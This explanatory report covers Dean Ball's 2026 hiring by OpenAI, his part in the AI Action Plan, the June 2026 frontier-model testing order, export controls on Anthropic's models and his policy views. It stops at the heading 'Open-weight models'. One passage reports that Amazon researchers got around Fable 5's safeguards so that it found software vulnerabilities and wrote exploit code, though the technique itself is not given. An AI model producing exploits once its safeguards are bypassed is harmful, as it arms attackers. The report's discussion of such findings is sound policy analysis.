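# OpenAI's hiring of Dean Ball and its Strategic Futures team

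## What happened in June 2026, and what does a reader need to know first?

Dean W. Ball is an American writer on AI policy. From April to August 2025 he worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where, according to his *Biography*, he was the "primary staff drafter" of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. On 18 June 2026 he announced that he would join OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, as Head of Strategic Futures, a new post leading a new team. He announced the move in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, and through the news site Axios, which ran the story as an exclusive. His start date was 6 July.

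Ball set out the terms in the newsletter post *That Untravell'd World*. The team would report to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and work on public policy proposals and on how the company governs itself. Ball would stay on as a nonresident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he had been a senior fellow. Graves and Bodach (2026), the foundation's two top executives, confirmed this the same day in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* and called it "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit". Ball also wrote that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit what he published, and that he would have turned the job down otherwise. Neither he nor the foundation mentioned his pay, whether he would hold OpenAI shares, or whether the fellowship carries a salary.

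### The reasons each side gave

In a statement published in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, Kwon praised Ball for having thought seriously about the questions that labs most need to get right, including risk and governance. He expected that they would sometimes disagree, which he thought was good, and he wanted Ball to "pressure-test and shape our thinking". By this account, OpenAI was hiring an in-house critic, and Ball had some claim to that description because he had often publicly criticised both the AI industry and the government.

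Journalists pointed to Ball's knowledge of Washington, which Kwon had not brought up. Axios observed that OpenAI, already more deft in Washington than its competitors, had gained someone who knows government. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) went further and tied the hire to the company's preparations that month to sell shares to the public and to the government's action against OpenAI's rival Anthropic six days before the announcement. The link to the Anthropic action looks weak, because six days is very little time for the discussions Ball later described. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, recorded between the announcement and his first day, he recalled that OpenAI had approached him "a little while ago" and that he had then worked out the shape of the team with its senior leaders. The share sale is harder to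 rule out as a motive, because it was a long-running plan and OpenAI could have wanted Ball both as a critic and as a Washington insider.

Ball has mostly explained why he wanted to work inside an AI lab. He had built his newsletter on the idea that the leading AI companies are a new kind of institution, and he compared their rise to that of modern finance in the Dutch Republic and Britain. He told The Cognitive Revolution that traders in options and other derivatives needed common rules before they could trust one another, and that the states of the time could not write them. He likewise expects governments to lack the expertise to keep up with AI, so the companies and private standard-setters will have to work out many of the norms themselves. He also expects governments to use AI as a policy tool, as they already use the financial system for purposes unrelated to banking.

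Ball said he had been unable to get past generalities when thinking about such things, both in the White House and outside it, even with good access to people and information. He wanted to see in detail where the technology was heading, and he thought the next 18 to 24 months might lay the foundations of AI policy. He added that this was true of his own career, and that other people can do good AI policy work from outside a lab.

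His reasons for choosing OpenAI over another lab are less substantial. He told Axios that many of the key recent breakthroughs had come from the company, and he praised its talent. When OpenAI approached him, he had been thinking about joining a lab for a few months but had not acted on it, partly because he was writing a book. He may have chosen OpenAI mostly because it asked. Ball acknowledged that he would be helping one company set its strategy against competitors, but said he still saw his purpose as getting the AI transition right for the country and the world, "probably the country first and foremost".

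### Frontier labs, OpenAI and internal governance

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The word "lab" is a little misleading, because these companies sell products to very large numbers of people as well as doing research.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger research efforts. It took its present form on 28 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation can make profits for its shareholders, but it must also advance a stated mission and consider the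 interests of everyone its business affects.

The Foundation owns a minority of the company's shares but controls it through special rights to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. Most of the people who oversee the company on behalf of the mission also sit on its board. All but one of the Foundation's directors were to serve on both boards, and a second was due to step back to observer status within a year.

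On 8 June 2026, ten days before Ball's announcement, OpenAI said it had confidentially filed draft paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), which would add public shareholders to this arrangement. A confidential filing lets a company start the regulator's review before it publishes its accounts. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported that the company told reporters a listing might "be a while", since some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff he expected to go public "within the next year", according to The News International's *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report* (2026), which cited The Information. A listing would matter to Ball's work because a decision to delay or restrict a model could then move OpenAI's share price.

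Internal governance, the other half of his brief, means the rules, bodies and habits by which a lab decides what to build, what to use in its own work and what to release. For instance, a lab may let its own researchers use a finished model months before any customer sees it, and someone has to decide whether that is safe and on what evidence. Ball believes that the labs will shape, and in some cases make, several of the most important decisions about AI through internal governance, and that most people underrate how much this matters.

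### The rules in June 2026

Ball took a policy job in a month when federal AI policy was changing from week to week. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a system for testing new models; the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the deadline at 1 August. Agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come before the public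 launch.

The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Even so, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), which traced the order's history, called it a notable departure for an administration that had campaigned against AI regulation. The White House withdrew an earlier draft on 21 May, after Trump reportedly worried that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. That draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days of access.

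Ten days after the signing, on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the government took a much blunter measure by sending Anthropic an export-control directive, which Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, traced to the Commerce Department. The directive covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The directive barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It did not bar Americans, but Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

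The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which ran its own tests of its own product and had an obvious interest in the result, replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It warned that if the government recalled models over findings this narrow, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and open process.

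Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its figures, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Officials cleared Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June. They lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (also reported in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July.

This affected OpenAI too. On 26 June it confirmed that its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, would at first go only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) attributed the decision to pressure from the administration, while Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, described it as a request. OpenAI went along but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Ball did not start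 work there until ten days later, so the episode can't be used to judge his influence. He commented on it in *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation essay dated 26 June, arguing that the "voluntary" programme had become an involuntary licensing regime and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

One cause of the confusion was that the United States had no general federal law on AI. The executive order invoked no existing statute, Just Security pointed out, and a mandatory permit system would have needed one or a new act of Congress. Export controls do rest on existing powers, which helps explain how officials could issue Anthropic an order that took effect immediately under one policy while asking for cooperation under another. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the resulting pattern of company-by-company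 interventions "shadow AI policy".

The law firm Pillsbury noted that New York and California were passing laws on frontier models, while the only federal framework was a bipartisan discussion draft that would also have temporarily overridden some state AI laws. In August, Tech Policy Press described another proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, as an attempt to add the accountability missing from the June order. The administration reportedly finished the testing framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare.

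### Timeline, April 2025 to December 2026

- April 2025: Ball joins OSTP.
- 23 July 2025: Trump announces the AI Action Plan, a date given in Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a watchdog group's hostile profile of Ball.
- August 2025: Ball leaves the government.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation under the control of its nonprofit.
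- 21 May 2026: The White House withdraws a first draft of the order on frontier models.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 8 June 2026: OpenAI discloses its confidential IPO filing.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 12 June 2026: Export controls lead Anthropic to disable both models.
- 18 June 2026: Ball announces his move to OpenAI.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI confirms a restricted first release for GPT-5.6.
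- 30 June 2026: The government lifts the controls on Anthropic, and access returns the next day.
- 6 July 2026: Ball's start date at OpenAI.
- Early August 2026: The administration reportedly completes its testing framework and keeps it unpublished.
- 22 October 2026: Ball lectures at Harvard on the future of human control over institutions, an event covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).
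- 18 November 2026: OpenAI publishes an essay adapted from the lecture, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views are his own.

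## What did Ball do in the White House, and how much of the AI Action Plan was his?

Ball came to government from think tanks, with a history degree and about a decade of work mostly on state and local policy. After graduating from Hamilton College in 2014, he worked for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. He then ran the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation, which awards scholarships and organises school debates, and managed a research programme on state and local government at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He turned to AI in his next post, at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and says on his website that his writing career began there. By the time he entered government, he was also writing *Hyperdimensional* and had briefly been a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation.

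Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025 as senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology. He reported to Michael Kratsios, the office's director and an assistant to the president. The Revolving Door Project credits Kratsios, a former board member of the Foundation for American Innovation, with getting Ball the job. Ball also worked with David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI. Alongside this job, he advised the National Science Foundation on AI and co-chaired three government groups. One steered the pilot of a national programme that gives researchers access to computing power, another coordinated federal work on machine learning, and the third brought together officials who use AI in their agencies.

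OSTP has little formal power, since it controls no budget and can't give agencies orders. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave soon after leaving, Ball put OSTP's staff at 25 or 30, compared with the 150 or so he had heard it had under President Biden. He found that influence went to whoever other officials wanted in meetings. He was also lucky that in late May Marco Rubio, who was running both the National Security Council and the State Department, reorganised the council, and much of its technology work moved to OSTP. Ball recalled that anything "vaguely AI-related" came to him by default.

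Ball announced his departure on 11 August, 19 days after the plan came out and less than four months after he arrived. He told Statecraft that carrying out the plan required people who knew how the agencies worked, which was not his strength, and that the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas.

### What is in the plan

In his first week back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave his advisers 180 days from 23 January 2025 to write the plan (AI Law Wiki, *America's AI Action Plan*). The White House asked the public for ideas and received more than 10,000 comments (R Street, *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*). Ball found a small number of them extremely useful, especially on electricity for data centres. Dairy farmers wrote in too, but Ball dropped the idea of a section on agriculture because he had too few proposals he was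 confident in.

The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each pillar has roughly a dozen objectives, each with an explanatory paragraph followed by a handful of recommended actions. Ball counts more than 90 actions. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counts 103.

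Ball and his colleagues limited the plan to steps that agencies could take with their existing legal powers and funding. Many of the actions have a named lead agency. ETO's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan, lists OSTP as the lead on a request for information about federal rules that hold back AI, for example. But the plan is a document of "shoulds", as Ball put it, without a single "shall". An agency could ignore its assignments without breaking the law, so the plan depended heavily on whether agency leaders had agreed to them beforehand and whether the White House kept pressing.

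Evaluation and federal adoption are two of the five parts of the plan that most directly concern frontier labs. For evaluation, the plan gives a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, and has the intelligence agencies track what Chinese labs can do. For adoption, it calls for the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, to make it easier for agencies to buy commercial AI.

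The plan is more guarded about state laws than its reputation suggests. It recommends withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but also leaving states free to pass "prudent" laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. Its effect therefore depends largely on who decides which laws are burdensome. The other two parts of the plan call for faster permits for data centres and their power supplies, and a programme to sell American AI abroad, from chips to applications, so that other countries build on American technology before they build on Chinese technology.

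Some of the plan's more unusual ideas got little attention. Ball later told The Cognitive Revolution that one passage refers indirectly to the military taking over the country's data centres in a national crisis. He thought readers had missed it because the wording was mundane.

### Who wrote it?

The plan is officially the work of Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, whose names appear on its introduction, which Chiang reproduces on his website. The House Science Committee's charter for a January 2026 subcommittee hearing on the plan, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), lists Kratsios as the only witness. Ball has never claimed to have their authority. The dispute is over who did the drafting under them, and descriptions of Ball's part differ considerably.

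Ball's biography describes him as the plan's "primary staff drafter". He put it more strongly to Statecraft, saying that he "personally held the pen" for the vast majority of the process and, at one point, "I wrote the plan". He also said that OSTP received the lead role within days of the inauguration. Drafting the plan gave him influence over its content, because agencies send in comments that contradict one another and the person with the draft decides which to accept.

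Ball also described designing the clearance process, in which agencies approve a text before it reaches the president. He sent each agency only the objectives that concerned it, including neighbouring actions under the same objective, because he expected that sending everyone the whole plan would lead to leaks, delays and objections from officials with no stake in the matter. By his reckoning, he ran between 20 and 40 separate negotiations at once. He used AI to simulate agencies' objections before he heard the real ones. White House offices saw the full text about a month before publication, and the agencies saw it only at the very end.

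Ball's first-hand account is detailed, and it would be risky to invent because dozens of officials took part and could contradict it. But it is still his own account, given to an interviewer who is also a friend. Ball said that by late April the draft was already about 75% similar to the published version, yet he had only joined in mid-April. He may have arrived with much of the content worked out, since he said he had done most of his research for the plan before he joined. But OSTP had held the assignment since January, and colleagues may have handed him a substantial draft. Ball did not say what existed on his first day, which matters more to his claim than his job title does.

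The best outside evidence of Ball's role is a post Kratsios wrote on the day Ball left, thanking him for his "tremendous work on the AI Action Plan". Dille reported the post for the government-technology site MeriTalk. Kratsios was Ball's direct superior and one of the plan's three signatories, so he knew who had done what, and he was writing a year before anyone had a reason to argue about it. But farewell messages are usually generous, and Kratsios did not specify what the work was.

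The other descriptions, from Ball's supporters and critics, add little evidence about his role. Graves and Bodach, who run his think tank, wrote of his "co-authorship", a more modest word than his own, even though they have an interest in his reputation. Revolving Door Project calls him the plan's "primary author", but it opposes the plan and campaigns against people who move between government and industry, so a larger role for Ball strengthens its case. Neither organisation helped draft the plan, and both may have taken their wording from Ball's earlier public statements.

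In June 2025, a month before the plan was published, the law firm Mintz described Sacks as the plan's "lead architect" in *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President’s Plan* (2025). This does not contradict Ball's claim, since Sacks could have set the direction while Ball wrote the text, which is how most government strategies are produced. But it shows that people were assigning credit loosely even before the plan was public.

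In August 2026, three unnamed White House officials told the New York Post that Ball had exaggerated his role. According to a summary of the story by SmarterX, a company that trains businesses in AI, they described him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas his colleagues regularly ignored. In the same story, officials warned OpenAI that hiring him could damage its relations with the administration. Because the three are anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether they worked in the White House in the spring of 2025 and so could know what Ball did there.

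They also had a motive to belittle him. Ball had been attacking the administration's AI policy for months, and the quarrel was already personal. In July Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, had called him AI's "supreme village idiot". Hayes, in *Do you know Ball?*, noted that Michael appeared to have reposted the New York Post story and suspected he was one of its sources. The repost is thin evidence of that, because Michael would have enjoyed the story even if he hadn't contributed to it.

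Some of what the officials said may well be true. Ball held none of the three formal ranks of assistant to the president, so "mid-level" fairly describes his place in the hierarchy, though "analyst" was not his title. He told Statecraft that he had expected to need a promotion to the lowest of those ranks, but then found that nobody cared. His colleagues may also have rejected many of his ideas. He has said that the plan combined many people's projects, and that political limits inside the administration kept some of his main interests out of it. He could still have drafted most of the text, and in SmarterX's account, the officials did not name anyone else who had.

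The plan's successive drafts, with their editing history, would show what Ball inherited and what he changed, as would the emails in which OSTP sent passages out for clearance. Outside the White House, the best place to look would be the Commerce Department's files, because Ball said the department received nearly all of the plan, given how often it features there. Both OSTP and Commerce are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold drafts and internal deliberations, and nobody appears to have published these.

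For now, "primary staff drafter" looks like a fair description of Ball's role. It is supported by a specific first-hand account and his supervisor's thanks, and the case against it is a general remark by anonymous opponents. "I wrote the plan" is too strong if it means that the policies were his. Trump had set the goal of American dominance in AI, three senior officials put their names to the plan, and the agencies negotiated over their own parts.

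Revolving Door Project calls Ball the "primary architect" of two executive orders that Trump issued with the plan. Executive Order 14318 speeds up federal permits for data centres, and Executive Order 14320 promotes exports of American AI. The evidence for Ball's role in the orders is weaker, because the group does not explain the basis for its claim and Ball's biography mentions neither order.

He did work on them. He told Statecraft that his office had run the consultations between agencies for all the orders associated with the plan, and he said approvingly that the orders were short because "they were written by a writer". He also explained the reasoning behind the data-centre order, which puts less weight on building on federal land than Biden's equivalent had. So he may have drafted both. But the Department of Energy had already identified 16 federal sites for data centres in April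 2025, the month he arrived, which suggests that at least part of the permitting policy came from other people.

### How much of the plan has the government carried out?

In a June 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ball said the plan read like three dozen separate objectives when it should have had one unifying strategy, and that he would have worked on this if he'd had two more months. He also wished he had stated more plainly that the plan was about general-purpose AI agents. He had written it partly for Washington readers to reread a year or two later, when he hoped they would take AI more seriously and understand the plan differently.

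Other material was left out for lack of time. Ball had wanted detailed studies of what stops particular industries from adopting AI, such as the rules on hospital record-keeping. He was especially keen on the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the government could have experimented directly because the department runs one of the country's largest health systems, holds enormous amounts of data and employs its own medical staff.

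The most consequential gap Ball identified was AI governance, on which he called the plan "relatively silent". He said this was because the administration had little appetite for the subject in 2025 and because he believed most of the answers required new laws, which the plan did not cover. Looking back, he would have included more on what officials should do when AI became frightening, and on how not to panic. He was speaking within days of the government's action against Anthropic, which surely influenced his view.

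Ball estimated that the administration had carried out 30 to 40% of the plan after 11 months, which he considered good. He included classified work, particularly on military uses of AI, and said that someone cleared to see everything would arrive at about the same figure. He had been out of government for ten months by then and gave no item-by-item count, so the figure is an informed guess by someone with a stake in the plan's success.

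The Wilson Center's audit, which runs to 27 August 2026, allows a rough check of Ball's estimate. It found that the administration had completed a public output for 7 of the 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on 9, and the auditors could not verify the remaining 33 from public information. By that count, the government had done 7% of the plan, or 59% if partly implemented items are included. Counting each of those items as half done gives about a third, which is within Ball's range. The audit can't confirm his estimate, however, because he relied partly on classified work that the auditors could not see.

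The audit found that agencies did best on recommendations they could implement by issuing a document, and much less well on those that required construction, money or agreement with companies and foreign governments. CAISI had evaluated several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but there was no public sign of how other agencies used its findings. The General Services Administration had set up new ways to buy AI and negotiated access to commercial systems. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the General Services Administration and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.

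The first data centre projects had entered a federal fast-track permitting process, and the Department of Energy had chosen four sites for its first round. The auditors found no completed data centre or measurable reduction in waiting times that they could credit to the plan. The export programme had drawn 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not publicly named any package that would receive priority.

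The administration went furthest on state laws, arguably further than the plan. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a process for identifying state AI laws the government might challenge and tied that process to federal grants. In January the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The plan includes withholding grants, but lawsuits are harder to reconcile with its promise not to interfere with prudent state laws, unless the administration sues only over laws that aren't prudent.

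A central aim of the plan was to get the rest of the world to adopt American AI. Since leaving government, Ball had spent part of his time reassuring foreign officials, especially Europeans, who feared that Washington would switch off American models in a dispute. His own complaint was that the June export controls on Anthropic's models, which he said came with about 90 minutes' notice, had confirmed their fears. He conceded that it was not for him to define the spirit of the plan, since "it's their administration", but the controls conflict with the export programme regardless of his reading, because they give foreign buyers a recent example of the risk of building on American AI.

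Ball blamed the most senior officials. He thought career civil servants and junior political appointees had read the plan and were carrying it out well, while cabinet secretaries reacted to events and did not consult strategy documents. He said the secretaries had first taken AI's risks too lightly and then overcorrected with measures that did little to address those risks. He was still fairly optimistic, because he thought the same officials were rediscovering some of the plan's ideas for themselves, including outside evaluation of models and a technically competent CAISI.

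Events have only partly supported that optimism. CAISI was still publishing evaluations over the summer, but by November officials at the centre, by then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press story based on unnamed sources, said the arrangement had raised concerns about the centre's independence.

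## What had Ball argued about AI policy before he started at OpenAI?

Ball opposed nearly every proposed AI regulation, with one exception that took up much of his working time. He explained why in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a Hyperdimensional essay he wrote in the spring of 2026, before Trump signed the order on testing new models. He described himself as a libertarian on most policy questions and a conservative by attachment. He opposed laws on algorithmic discrimination and algorithmic pricing, rules against misinformation, most limits on how businesses and consumers use AI, taxes or regulations meant to protect jobs from AI, and any pause or ban on AI development.

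The exception was catastrophic risk, meaning extreme damage caused by people misusing an advanced AI system, such as a cyberattack on hospitals or power plants. He argued that markets handle this badly because the damage can exceed the AI company's value. If someone used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, a company worth $800 billion would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to take extra care. He also thought that security agencies would step in anyway once models became useful as weapons, so people who distrust the state should help define its role early.

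Ball left out the risk that AI itself might try to kill or enslave humanity. A reader he addressed as Congressman Beyer asked him why, given that leading AI scientists had warned of it for years. In his Hyperdimensional reply, Ball pointed to progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He also expected information to stay scattered, because a chipmaker, for example, will insist that its AI agents keep its data from competitors. He thought the returns to intelligence were very high but not unlimited. He conceded that an AI could plausibly design a bioweapon capable of wiping out humanity, but this changes little in his policies, since he already wanted strong biosecurity to guard against human misuse.

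### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Ball had opposed California's SB 1047, a bill aimed at much the same risks. In an email published in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he wrote that the bill would make developers guarantee under penalty of perjury that a model had no "hazardous capability", whether it acted alone or on someone's instructions. He objected that this is very hard to promise of a general-purpose tool. He also thought the bill served a small group of people who feared for humanity's survival, and he called its scenarios of models escaping from data centres "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law".

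The legislature passed the bill later that year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. After the veto, Ball warned that efforts to over-regulate AI would probably continue and that the subject might become just another left-wing cause, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sat.

Supporters saw the bill as much more modest. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, which presented their case, described it as making AI companies take some steps to reduce risk. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* lists third-party audits, incident reports, safety protocols and whistleblower protections among the bill's contents, and adds that OpenAI lobbied for the veto. The best reply to Ball is that he later supported much of this list. Checking whether a developer follows its own safety plan is still different from making it guarantee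 what strangers will do with its model. But Ball had also dismissed the underlying danger as science fiction, and by 2026 he had changed his mind about cyberattacks at least.

Ball supported SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, in 2025, largely because he was impressed by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. He still worried about regulating too early. He told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that his big concern was locking in a bad arrangement and so bringing about the future everyone wanted to avoid. But waiting also has dangers. Ball said that people in AI policy had spent three years hoping to prevent the kind of overreaction he saw in June 2026.

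### State laws and federal preemption

By then Ball was praising the states. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all require large developers to publish safety plans. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the transparency language in the three laws was "remarkably similar". Illinois also requires audits. Connecticut and Virginia had authorised studies or pilots of private organisations that would check AI companies, and Ohio was considering a stronger version.

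Advocates of preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws, say that companies can't be expected to follow a patchwork of different rules. Ball accepted the complaint and wanted a federal law, but he thought that most advocates were attacking the wrong state laws. He thought the frontier safety laws were well drafted, often had the industry's support and dealt with urgent problems. He saw the real patchwork in the laws on consumer protection and algorithmic pricing, and in the hundreds of laws on deepfakes. He was especially critical of an Illinois law that allows only humans to provide mental-health services. He thought a chatbot could break it by trying to help a user who says he is sad.

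Ball wanted Congress to put the three states' transparency rules into federal law. Khan (2026) raises the most serious problem with this kind of plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI proposal with the same title. SB 53 is already in force, with its own definitions and penalties, while many of the federal tests, standards and auditors that would replace it do not exist. If Congress overrides the state laws before the federal system is running, there could be years in which neither works. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until then. Ball acknowledged that building the system would take time but did not propose a delay.

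### The case against government monopoly

Ball's greatest fear was that the American state would keep the best AI for itself and a few organisations it trusted. He called this "the ultimate dystopia to avoid", and in early 2026 the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic convinced him it was a real possibility.

Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic's Claude was the only language model that the Pentagon could use for classified work. The contract, which the Biden administration negotiated and the Trump administration expanded in July 2025, barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that find and kill targets with no human involved. Officials later demanded the right to any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. On 4 March the Pentagon formally notified the company that it was a supply chain risk. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen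 (2026) called this step unprecedented against an American company.

Ball took the government's reasons seriously in *Clawed*, which he wrote for Hyperdimensional during the dispute. Officials feared that Anthropic might withdraw Claude during a military operation, and that its restrictions would spread to other contractors whose products relied on Claude. Ball agreed that the military probably shouldn't accept such terms. He wrote that a manufacturer may certify a jet only up to a certain altitude, but that this is different from telling the air force where it may fly. He also thought officials were probably right to regard Anthropic as a political enemy, which made depending on it harder to accept.

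Ball could have made his case more strongly by pointing out that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not a chief executive who withholds one.

Ball objected to the punishment. The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract, advised its contractors against accepting similar restrictions, or written a new purchasing rule for AI in classified work. Instead, it used a measure that he said was meant for companies controlled by foreign adversaries. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, went further and said he would stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Ball doubted that this was legal. Taken literally, it would have cut Anthropic off from chips and cloud computing and forced Nvidia, Google and Amazon to sell their stakes, and he called it an attempt at "corporate murder".

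Ball saw private property as the principle at stake. He asked readers to imagine the military demanding everyone's search history from Google and threatening the company with the same designation if it refused. He argued that a government that can do this can set its own terms for anything a company owns. Gizmodo's *'Corporate Murder'* presented the essay as a rare public break by a Republican. Ball later told The Cognitive Revolution that he would have resigned over the designation if he had still been in the White House.

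The government's actions were narrower than Hegseth's threat. By June, Ball understood that the designation applied only to contracts with the Pentagon proper, where officials were phasing Claude out. Other agencies were still using it, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly accepted both of Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic was challenging the designation in a federal appeals court. Ball's criticism of the method still stands, but different parts of the government clearly wanted different things, which makes a coordinated takeover of frontier AI look less likely.

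The 2 June testing order worried Ball more as a long-term danger, although he was gentler about the people behind it. He argued first that because the tests are classified, the public might not know that a model existed, let alone what officials had found or which of its abilities they had decided to restrict.

These decisions would then fall to very few people. Ball's rough guess was 20, of whom 15 knew little about AI, and senior officials have many other responsibilities. He sees society as an information-processing system in which everyone works in parallel on what to do about a new technology. Legislatures can draw on that work only when the facts are public. He thought AI policy specialists had made reasonable progress since 2023 on how to handle models as capable as Mythos, and that the administration was repeating Washington's early mistakes because its officials were talking mostly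 to one another.

Users also provide information that officials can't get in a laboratory. Ball strongly disagreed with some of Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5, for instance, but he expected that large-scale public use would have shown the company how to make the model more useful without making it less safe.

The final step in Ball's argument is from secret testing to exclusive access. He expected that if officials chose who could use a model, they would mostly choose organisations that already had money and power, including the federal government itself. Nobody else would be able to see how those organisations used it, which he considered incompatible with a democratic republic. In the extreme case, he argued, a state with sole access would have an unprecedented instrument of tyranny, and the public would lose the scientific and economic benefits. He said he would make the same criticism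 of any president.

There is a good security case for the order. As Just Security argued, whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw is a fairly objective question, which makes it a better basis for a legal threshold than many other AI risks. Keeping the tests secret is also useful, since published tests could show attackers what works and help developers train models to pass. Jenny Marron, executive director of the think tank IAPS, welcomed the order as the start of institutions that will be needed as models become more capable. Ball called the NSA's cyber expertise excellent and wanted security agencies to keep working with the labs, but he objected to their acting as regulators.

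Analysts also disagreed about how much control the order gave the government. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described an administration reluctant to regulate AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray was more cautious in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), noting that a voluntary system with review periods and "trusted partners" could become one that companies felt obliged to follow. The Brennan Center doubted that the government was ready to do the work, citing deep staff cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency and a purge of the NSA's leadership. Those losses support Ball's worry about the quality of decisions.

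Ball's argument is strongest on secrecy and expertise, and weakest where it infers a monopoly from them. The government's early access under the order lasts at most 30 days and is meant to help it prepare for releases, not prevent them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* noted that researchers had already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with freely available models, so an exclusive lead in that field might not last. Ball also told The Cognitive Revolution that the government could in principle commandeer the labs' computing power under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, but that it wouldn't because the state and the labs depend on each other. More likely, the government and approved companies would regularly get the best models weeks or months before everyone else, which would still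 give them a worrying advantage but fall far short of sole access.

### Open-weight models

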